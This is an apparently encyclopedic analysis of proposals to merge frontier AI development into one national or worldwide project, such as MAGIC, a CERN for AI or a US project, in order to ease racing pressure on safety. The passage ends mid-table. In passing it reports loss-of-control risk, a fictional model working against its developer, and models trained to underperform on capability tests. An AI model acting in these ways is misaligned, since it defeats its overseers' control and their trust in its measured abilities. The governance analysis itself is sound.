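# A single national or international AGI project as a way to remove racing pressure on safety

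## The idea of a single project and the problem it is meant to solve

A single artificial general intelligence (AGI) project is a proposed organisation that would do all of the most advanced AI development within a country, an alliance or the whole world. AGI means an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are competing to build it. They are called frontier developers because they train the most capable models. A single project would merge their work under one government or a group of governments. It could then spend as long on safety as necessary, provided that no competitor was close enough to overtake it. The idea appeals to people with very different aims, including some who want an American project to beat China to AGI and others who want a world laboratory that includes China.

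Much of the worry is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, which may come soon after AGI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of human control as the default outcome if companies build such systems soon, and human extinction as the likely result. People who don't share this view can still think that developers should have more time for testing than a race allows.

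### Why a careful developer may lose

Making an AI system safe takes time and computing power that the developer could have used to make it more capable. Testers need weeks with a model before its release. Researchers who study its behaviour need chips that could be training its successor. Sometimes the developer must also hold back an ability that customers would have paid for. Some writers call these sacrifices the alignment tax or safety tax.

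A developer without rivals could do this safety work and lose little but time, but a developer with a close rival may lose its place. A rival that skips the work releases its model first, wins the customers and investors, and pays for a larger model the year after. Racing pressure is the incentive to cut safety work because a rival may finish first, and it can affect people even if they all dislike the result. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) follows Amanda Askell and colleagues in describing such a race as a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes that it gains by defecting.

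If a safe method adds little time or expense, developers can adopt it without falling behind, and the race to AGI hardly matters. If it adds a lot, someone has to change the competition. Governments could limit the pace of development for every developer without merging them. Companies could also agree to pause when a model crosses some danger threshold, although Felstead warns that fear of antitrust action may deter them from cooperating. Centralisation, which merges several frontier developers into a single project, is the most drastic of these remedies because it removes the competitors.

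Merging is supposed to help by increasing a developer's lead over its nearest competitor, even though safety work takes just as long. A developer can do that work and stay in front only if the work adds less time than its lead. Suppose that company A is one month ahead of company B and nine months ahead of company C, and that a safe system takes five months longer to build than an unsafe one. If A does the safety work and the others don't, B finishes four months before A. If A and B merge, their nearest competitor is C, and the merged project can do the safety work and still finish four months ahead.

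C in this example is a holdout, a state, company or group that stays outside the single project and keeps developing AI. The example also leaves out any gain in speed from pooling the two companies' chips. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers that gain. A merged American project might develop AI faster at first and build a larger lead over China, which would let it slow down later. In their account, the time to slow down is between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is most valuable.

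### A current case: Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. This voluntary framework ties safeguards to model capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment, regardless of what others did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

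Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under this version, Anthropic would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed that it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

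The text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more particular than the press reports. An appendix on competitors keeps the promise to delay in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models. (The working threshold for these is, roughly, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.)

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
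- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can itself make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Bloomberg's sentence leaves out the second situation, in which Anthropic promises to be careful if everybody else is. But even together, the two promises don't cover the situation that a race would produce, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, though it may still choose to, as it made explicit in version 3.1 that April. In the appendix, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is markedly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay to do so.

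The company's stated reason is the collective action problem. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026), the post announcing the new version, also gave other reasons. The company's tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards it might later need were also beyond the ability of any single company. Anthropic cited a RAND report on the security of model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND judged the highest level of protection "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require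 help from the national security community. This is a separate argument for involving the state, and it would hold even without a race.

The case proves less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and that it had met its existing standard alone and at reasonable cost. The case therefore shows a developer preparing for racing pressure, but not one that gave up a safeguard. The account is also Anthropic's own, and a company that wants to keep competing has an interest in finding unilateral restraint pointless. Still, Anthropic had promised to pause whatever its rivals did, then withdrew the promise and named its rivals as a reason. This is good evidence that racing pressure affects what companies are willing to commit to.

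The exceptions may soon matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expects rather than those it has observed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still included an appendix on competitors. If its terms are unchanged, Anthropic's obligations now depend largely on how close and how careful its competitors are. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real", though he also thinks that good practice can spread between companies. He rejects a halt, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed early training of its next model by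 six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

In the policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. This is close to a common rule, and Anthropic does not conclude that developers should merge. People can therefore agree that racing puts pressure on safety and still reject a single project.

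### From Bostrom to the present proposals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the reasoning for a single project in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a race would tempt teams to skimp on safety, and that collaboration would reduce the haste, allow more investment in safety and lower the risk of violent conflict. It would also let researchers share ideas about how to control the system. By collaboration he meant anything from two teams pooling their efforts to a large international project. He cited the particle physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station as precedents for the scale, but thought the project would need much stricter security and that its scientists might have to work in physical isolation from the rest of the world. The idea of putting a dangerous technology under one international body goes back at least to the 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic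 energy.

OpenAI has promised to follow a small version of this idea. In its 2018 charter, which Felstead quotes, it said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. The arrangement involves no government and no ban. OpenAI would assist whichever project was ahead, as long as it judged that project careful enough, and the promise binds only OpenAI.

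Since 2023 the proposals have grown to national and international scale. That year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would have the sole right to develop advanced AI while its member states prohibited such work everywhere else. Other writers have called for a "CERN for AI", a jointly funded public laboratory, although they differ on what it should do. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* that the United States government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the plan, drew on Aschenbrenner and on earlier writing by Amodei for their scenario of a US National Project. Forethought, a research organisation, has examined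 merging all western development, and its researchers have also proposed as a model Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964.

### Three choices that separate the versions

These proposals differ in who belongs, whether development outside the project remains legal, and whether the project builds AGI or only does research. The holdouts from an American project include China and perhaps some allies, while those from a worldwide project are the few states that refuse to sign and anyone who works in secret. If outside development is banned, the project needs less of a lead because its members can stop competitors. A project that only studies safety can make careful methods easier for everyone to adopt, but it leaves the companies separate and still racing.

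| Version | Who belongs | Development outside | What the project does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assist clause | Companies, by choice | Legal | Builds AGI |
| US national project | One state | No agreed ban; the US seeks control over it by getting ahead | Builds AGI and more advanced systems |
| Single western project | Developers in the US and allied countries | Ends in the West, continues elsewhere | Builds AGI |
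| Intelsat model | An alliance led by the US | A treaty can bind members only | Builds AGI |
| MAGIC | Potentially all states, by treaty | Banned for advanced AI | Builds AGI |
| CERN model | A group of states, in some versions open to all | Usually legal | Usually research; in some versions also frontier models |

### The argument, premise by premise

Supporters of the different versions rarely set out their reasoning in full. The case for a project that builds AGI comes to this:

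1. Competition between frontier developers causes them to invest too little in safety.
2. Merging the developers into a single project removes that competition.
3. Holdouts stay far enough behind that the project can afford to go slowly.
4. The project spends the time it gains on safety.
5. Nobody captures the project, which is to say that no small group, government or member state uses it for its own ends.

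Therefore a single project would make the arrival of advanced AI safer than continued competition would.

The argument needs all five premises, and each one fails in a different way. If premise 1 is false, and developers are careless because they do not believe in the danger, a merged project run by the same people will be careless too. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition for a worldwide project with an enforced ban, but a national project removes only domestic competition, so the argument then depends on premise 3 to deal with foreign competitors. Premise 3 covers theft as well as speed, because a holdout that copies the model weights eliminates the lead immediately. Premise 4 is about what the people in charge choose to do, since a lead gives them time to be cautious but they may still prefer to use it for something else. If premise 5 fails, the project may build a system that does exactly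 what its controllers want, and the result may be bad for everyone else.

Barnett and Scher's list of hurdles for a US National Project overlaps with these premises. The project would have to keep its lead, avoid building a system that escapes control and avoid an authoritarian seizure of power. They add that it would also have to avoid war, keep advanced capabilities from terrorists and convert its advantage in AI into a decisive advantage over other states. The last hurdle arises because the lead is temporary. If four months of it remain after the safety work, company C can build the unsafe version once those months have passed, unless somebody is able to stop it.

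## The case for one government-led national project

Most plans for a national project are American because most of the leading companies are. Some supporters want the United States to build AGI before China does. Others want a developer that is free to slow down. In 2026 a third group, on the political left, began to argue for taking the technology away from its current owners.

### Racing to win

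In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Commission defined AGI as a system that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the Defense Department to give its highest priority rating to these companies' supplies. Neither measure would merge the companies, so they would go on racing each other with public money.

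*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes in more detail how a national project would work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including special forces operators, former government hackers and researchers at the leading AI companies. They see the prize as a "decisive – possibly permanent" advantage over America's adversaries. The project would build its own secure data centre and disrupt similar projects abroad. They take loss of control seriously, largely because a weapon that behaves unpredictably is no use to its owner, and they want the project to test its methods of control before deciding which capabilities to develop. But they also want it to balance that work against "an imperative for speed".

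### A lead that buys time

The best-known case for a national project is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects that a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies will convince Washington that AGI is close. In his forecast, the leading companies then "voluntarily" merge, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He expects a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the state, much like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and doubts that the government will literally nationalise the companies.

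His argument about safety starts from the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Competing companies might all rush through it. Western companies would have to agree to slow down together to "spend some of our lead" on safety, whereas a merged project could decide to do so on its own. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. He also argues that a company's chief executive should not have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal.

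Aschenbrenner gives the example of a new system whose safety measurements look ambiguous. A three-month delay would help settle them, but intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He offers no rule for what the project should do, and admits that he is "not confident" the government would be competent. The example supports his case less than he needs, because a merger lets one person decide to wait but doesn't make waiting more attractive when a rival is close behind.

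Forethought's researchers also question the forecast. They accept that the government will want to be heavily involved in AGI, but point out that defence contracts would allow this without a merger. They also don't think rising costs must leave only one developer, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, which the Project depends on.

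### Projects meant to be careful

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a slowdown branch in which a merger serves caution. The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, finds evidence that its best model is working against it. The company restricts the model and returns to an older, safer one, which slows its progress. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies behind it and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The extra chips make up for the delay, so the company can be careful without China overtaking it. The scenario is fiction and can't show that consolidation would work, but it does spell out an order of events in which the decision to slow down comes before the merger.

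Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a project. She asks what would make one safe if it came, and proposes seven features, based partly on interviews with specialists:

- Technical staff report dangerous capabilities at fixed intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up beforehand.
- Both staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and the project needs a positive argument for safety before each new stage.
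- A board of technical experts has legal power from Congress to approve or refuse new training runs.
- Auditors check how the project manages its risks, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- A geopolitics division tracks rival projects and plans for theft, military threats and attempts to seize power from inside.
- Another team develops ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
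- The board sets limits on how much authority AI systems have in research.

She also wants the leadership to keep the option of giving up on rapid AGI development, which is the clearest difference between the two kinds of project. If the system looked unsafe and China were three months behind, a project meant to win would have a reason to continue. A project meant to be careful would need a way to stop and people with the authority to use it. An American project could begin with either purpose and change to the other under a new president.

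### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. He said he had long thought so but wasn't sure, and that such a project did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". He was speaking during a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, when several executives were publicly worrying about nationalisation. Altman did not offer to hand over OpenAI, but his remark shows that the head of a leading developer finds the idea reasonable.

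By June the subject was being discussed well beyond AI circles. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, had warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a tax to collect shares in the companies.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the AI companies nationalized, which goes much further than taking shares in them. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that a handful of untrustworthy owners control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. He cites a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and a colleague who resigned over the danger. He writes that the companies are either building something that might end humanity or exaggerating its power to raise money. Readers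 took his October column for a bailout plan, and he replied in November. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) insists that the owners should get nothing because this is "a sovereignty question". His case is about who holds the power, so it doesn't depend on a lead over China, but it does require a government that people can trust with the technology.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make an argument closer to the problem of racing in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They write that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what Google and Meta would do with AI and promised to develop it in humanity's interest, but that market incentives then turned both companies into the same kind of corporation as Google and Meta. If that is right, replacing the managers would achieve little while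 the incentives remained, and public ownership would at least remove the investors.

On the other side, Adam Thierer writes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every revolution in communications technology brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, jobs or security. This is fair as history, but it leaves open whether AI is dangerous in a way that the earlier technologies weren't.

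### The conditions a US project would have to meet

In the US National Project described by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) Technical Governance Team, the government takes more and more control of domestic AI development by merging the companies, backing one of them or starting its own project. Meanwhile, it tries to stop other countries from advancing. It then uses AI systems to automate AI research, builds systems far more capable than human experts, and gains a military advantage large enough to limit AI development everywhere else. Barnett and Scher oppose the plan but think the US government may well try it.

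Their conditions go beyond keeping ahead and keeping control. The government would have to measure its lead, which is hard when a rival can train a model to do badly on tests or run a secret project. The technology would also have to become powerful enough for the United States to stop others from building superintelligence. Further progress might need more chips than the United States owns, or automated research might bring diminishing returns. Even a superintelligent system might not overcome nuclear deterrence if an enemy could still strike back after an American attack. In that case, the United States would have taken the risks of superintelligence without gaining the power to stop others from building it.

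Barnett and Scher also rate the main risks of the project against those of a lightly regulated private industry like today's.

| Risk | Private industry, lightly regulated | US National Project |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | High | High |
| Misuse | High | Low |
| War | Medium | High |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or another bad lock-in | Medium | High |

These are the judgements of two people who favour an international halt, and they measured nothing. The first row is still important here, because they think a national project would do little about loss of control, even though it would keep dangerous tools from terrorists. The project would be racing China instead of companies. They see one safety advantage, which is that the government would have fewer developers to stop if it became convinced that the work was too dangerous.

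### How the government could set one up

The legal tool supporters mention most is the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president direct where scarce materials, services and facilities go. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this second power might amount to a ban on private frontier development. If the government directed the computing power needed for large training runs to its own project, other developers would keep their owners but could not train a frontier model. She adds that it is contested whether the government could do this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

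Ackerman had already examined the Act's limits in November 2025, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and the next year Congress let Title II of the Act, which allowed the president to requisition property, expire. Ackerman wants Congress to restore it. Even without it, he expects the government to have great influence if the companies run short of money, since it could set contract rates "just pennies shy of confiscatory". But the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, which is a serious obstacle to the plan to pay nothing.

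The routes differ mainly in what they would let the government order.

| Route | What the government could order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | The work it pays for | The company can refuse |
| Priority contract under Title I | Its own work first, ahead of other customers | The company keeps its other projects |
| Allocation under Title I | Where chips and computing services go | Courts or Congress may object |
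| Public-private joint venture | Whatever the founding agreement allows, such as security rules or approval of training runs | The partners must agree |
| Minority shareholding | Very little without voting control | Other shareholders can outvote it |
| Golden share | A stop to certain decisions, through a veto | A veto can't make a company do more safety work |
| Outright purchase | Anything the owners could, including a merger or a slower pace | Price, and staff can leave |

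In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim reports growing interest in golden shares, which would give the government a veto when public safety is at risk. The effect on racing pressure would depend largely on how many companies the veto covered. A veto over one company would only hold that company back, but a veto used in the same way over every frontier company would be a common rule that didn't require them to merge.

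The official moves reported in autumn 2026 were much smaller than a national project. President Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The model is the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not include a board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a stake of 5 per cent. The agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside audits, but is voluntary. None of this would merge the companies or put the government in charge of their research. Trump has also rejected calls to slow down and said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. A project that began under him would therefore be more likely to serve the first purpose, winning,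 than the second.

### Money and computing power

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, depending on the price index. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. That is at least twenty times as much in a single year, although some of it will go on warehouses and other non-AI uses. The gap is smaller, but still there, after adjusting for the size of the economy. Barnett and Scher put the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at about half a per cent of GDP each in their peak years, which would be somewhat over $150 billion today.

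Buying the companies would be far more expensive. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, and CoinGape reports that OpenAI was seeking $1.4 trillion. Together they would cost about a hundred times as much as the bomb. A 9.9 per cent stake in each would cost about $340 billion. Buying both companies would still leave out Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet. The price would be much lower if the markets rejected the companies first, which is Schneier and Sanders's condition. Unless share prices collapsed, a project in the near future would probably rely on contracts or the Defense Production Act.

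Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that a national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That would be roughly 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend. The estimate assumed that the government would spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak, which Epoch AI put at 0.8 per cent, or some $240 billion a year. It also assumed that the project would combine the country's AI chips for one run and that the government would use its powers to secure enough electricity.

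No such project began in 2025, and the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about three times the yearly sum that Epoch AI assumed, so public money would add less now than it would have in 2025. But the government could still pool chips that now belong to several competitors and use them for a single model.

### Guarding the model weights

Many supporters think security is enough to justify a national project, whether or not it reduces racing between companies. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably cannot withstand a full Chinese effort to steal its weights. Researchers would need strict vetting, constant monitoring and rooms built for classified work, and the government might have to guard the data centres. Harris and Harris describe a scenario in which an American company gets close to superintelligence and Chinese intelligence notices. Chinese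 spies could then copy what they need, quietly sabotage the company's further work and give the stolen technology to Chinese developers to finish. Harris and Harris believe that all the leading American companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". One researcher told them of a joke at his company that it was the leading Chinese AI lab. Much of this evidence comes from unnamed insiders, so outsiders cannot check it.

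A merger should reduce the risk of stolen model weights because it leaves fewer systems to defend. Suppose that five companies have equally good models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single project with the same defences would have a 10 per cent chance.

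Forethought replies that a single project would face stronger attacks. It would be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services would try harder and start earlier, perhaps before the new security was ready. On the figures above, the merger would still be safer unless the attacks became about four times as likely to succeed. But the same attackers can use the same method on several companies, so the five chances are not really independent, which reduces the advantage of merging. The merged project might also have a better model than any of the five, so one theft would do more damage.

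Forethought's researchers also doubt that defending fewer systems requires fewer developers. The government could provide strong security to several companies, or order them to pay for it themselves. A very large project also has more buildings and employees for a spy to target. They conclude that merging would do more to keep weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the strongest motive and the resources to keep trying.

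Harris and Harris point out that American data centres contain many components made in China, some of which an attacker could use for spying or sabotage. A merger would not remove this weakness. Moving production of these components to the United States would take years, so a project in a hurry would have to start with equipment it could not fully trust.

### Speed, bureaucracy and staff

Pooling computing power should make a merged project faster, at least at first. In *AI 2027*, a merger makes OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power two and a half times as large. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power developers use for their largest training runs grew four to five times a year up to 2024. At that rate, the merger equals about seven months of growth.

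But the project gets this gain only once, while anything that slows its work adds to the delay every month. Forethought expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic, and perhaps less innovative because fewer teams would be trying different ideas. If this slowed progress by 20 per cent, a seven-month gain would be gone in about three years. Pooling therefore helps most if AGI is close when the merger happens. But a late merger would lose some of the gain to moving people and rebuilding systems. Aschenbrenner wants the government to start early for this reason, though he expects it to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb.

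The project would also need the companies' researchers. Aschenbrenner's security rules would give them less freedom to leave, and people who can earn a fortune elsewhere may not accept that. Some would object to military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, some resigned, and the company let the contract end. Others would want to join but would fail the vetting. According to Harris and Harris, a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier companies are Chinese nationals, whom they regard as a security risk because the Chinese state is known to put pressure on people with ties to the mainland. If the project excluded them all, it would lose much of the talent that the merger was meant to bring together. Barnett and Scher list pay, computing power, good data and patriotism as ways to persuade companies to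 join, and these might also persuade some of their staff. The government can use the Defense Production Act to redirect a company's chips, but not to keep a researcher who wants to resign.

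## The case for one worldwide laboratory: MAGIC and the CERN model

Unlike an American national project, which would still be racing China, a worldwide laboratory would have no rivals, provided that China joined it and nobody continued developing AGI in secret. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose such a laboratory in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*.

The MAGIC proposal gives the laboratory four defining features. It would be exclusive, so no one else could train a model above a set size. It would be focused on safety, building AI as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. It would be secure, with computers cut off from the internet and staff who accept background checks, monitoring of how they live and the threat of prison for leaks. It would be collective, with member states supporting it together and sharing what it produces. The proposal suggests somewhere like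 Singapore as a site because it is on good terms with both the United States and China.

Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because they think inspecting a model after training is too late. Many proposed rules would do this, but a model might gain dangerous abilities during training. Nobody controls biological weapons by waiting until someone has made them. So someone has to watch the training itself and be able to stop it, which in their view requires a single facility. This last step is the weakest, because inspectors could also watch training at several companies, and Hausenloy and colleagues give little reason to think inspectors couldn't stop it there too.

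### Time for slower methods

MAGIC would begin with models about as large as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. It would first try to build a "provably safe" system no more capable than existing ones. If that worked, it would slowly move on to more capable systems, and otherwise it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this approach carries a safety tax. One design they mention is cognitive emulation, which imitates the steps of human reasoning so that people can predict the system's limits. They concede that none of the safe designs they list can compete with an ordinary model with more computing power. On an open market, customers would choose the ordinary model. Under the ban, nobody could sell them a new one, so MAGIC could take as long as it needed. No other proposal for a single project is as explicit about using its time for safety.

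The standard of proof is the difficulty, because nobody knows how to prove that a large model is safe, and the three authors admit that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs. If the proof never came, MAGIC would amount to a permanent halt plus a research institute. That might satisfy people who fear extinction, but it would not satisfy a government that had joined for the economic benefits.

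They also concede that many research groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed facility. They would therefore allow a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That would bring back some variety but leave more places to guard.

### The computing threshold

Developers train advanced models on thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, so the ban would be based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two limits. Developers who exceed the lower "Frontier Threshold" would have to accept audits and closer monitoring by their own governments. Governments would prohibit training above the higher "Horizon Threshold" by default. They propose requiring cloud-computing companies to block training runs that reach 10²⁴ calculations. *An International Agreement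 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty for a halt, has the same ceiling.

This limit was strict even in 2023, when training GPT-4 had already taken about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twenty times the limit. But a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace has continued, it halved four and a half times between October 2023, when the proposal came out, and October 2026. A developer could then do with 10²⁴ calculations what had taken about 2.3 × 10²⁵ in 2023, roughly the amount GPT-4 used. To keep capabilities where they were, the members would have had to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²².

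Hausenloy and colleagues foresee this and want MAGIC to lower the threshold over time. Each cut, however, would bring in smaller companies and eventually universities, so the members would have more and more people to watch. (How they could check a worldwide ban at all is a large question of its own.)

A limit on training also does nothing about models that already exist. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, judging by its published size and training data. That is three times the limit. Anyone can download the weights, so a treaty signed now could prevent a successor but could not recall existing copies.

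### What members would get

MAGIC's early products would be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hausenloy and colleagues hope for medical breakthroughs, which all members could share because copying knowledge costs almost nothing. If MAGIC later built general systems that were safe enough, member states would use them to automate much of their economies and share the gains "equitably". Because a state could receive these benefits without access to the most sensitive research, nearly every country could join the ban while only a few vetted scientists see that research.

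For a country without a frontier developer, this is a good offer. It gives up an industry it doesn't have and gains some influence over a technology that foreign companies now control. The United States would give up far more. By the valuations they were seeking in autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone are worth about $3.4 trillion, and in exchange Washington would get a share of products that nobody has made yet. It could not even estimate the share, because the proposal has no formula for dividing the gains and no rules for voting. (Weighted votes are a central feature of the Intelsat model.)

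The MAGIC proposal deliberately leaves political feasibility aside. In its scenario, the United States and a few other countries first ban large training runs at home, then build a treaty on those bans. It cites as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals within a few years, and people could keep using refrigerators, whereas under MAGIC governments would impose the ban before anyone had found a substitute.

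### The Island and GUARD

Ian Hogarth, an investor with a small stake in Anthropic, had suggested a similar laboratory six months earlier. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the Financial Times, he describes a thought experiment called the Island. Researchers would try to build what he calls God-like AI in a sealed facility, and every other attempt would be illegal. The main difference from MAGIC is that companies could sell a system "off-island" once it was provably safe. Hogarth also wanted a practical plan to turn the existing companies into a CERN-like organisation.

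MAGIC's ban and laboratory would begin together. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI that Miotti co-wrote, instead has countries first adopt laws and policies meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the next phase, they would set up GUARD, an international laboratory for research on safe AI, and institutions to keep rivalry between states from breaking the agreement. Governments could therefore stop the race before agreeing on who would run the laboratory.

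The proposal removes the competition through a worldwide cap on computing power. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, argues that the cap lets MAGIC do its research without getting locked into a race. The laboratory gives states a reason to accept the cap and a place to look for safer methods. Without the cap, every competitor could keep developing AI alongside the laboratory. A treaty that imposed the cap without creating a laboratory would relieve racing pressure just as well, if enough states signed it.

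### What people mean by a CERN for AI

Most plans for a "CERN for AI" include the laboratory without the ban. Chatham House describes an AI coalition inspired by CERN as an increasingly prominent proposal among academics and policymakers. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the overlapping and competing descriptions into five concepts, and proposes judging the value of each and the obstacles to it with Michael Porter's five forces, a tool from business strategy. A company uses the tool to assess how much pressure it faces from rivals, how easily new ones can enter the market, how much power its suppliers and customers have, and what people could use instead of its product.

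A public AI developer would have to buy chips from the same suppliers as Google and win over people who already use ChatGPT. MAGIC would avoid two of Porter's five forces, competition from existing rivals and the threat of new entrants, because a treaty would outlaw both.

The plans differ in how many developers they envisage. In 2022 Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* proposed a multilateral institute, based at an American university, to promote innovation and train talent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of needing a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian project. He admits in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that accounts for the interests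 of companies and states.

| Plan | What the laboratory would do | Effect on the number of frontier developers |
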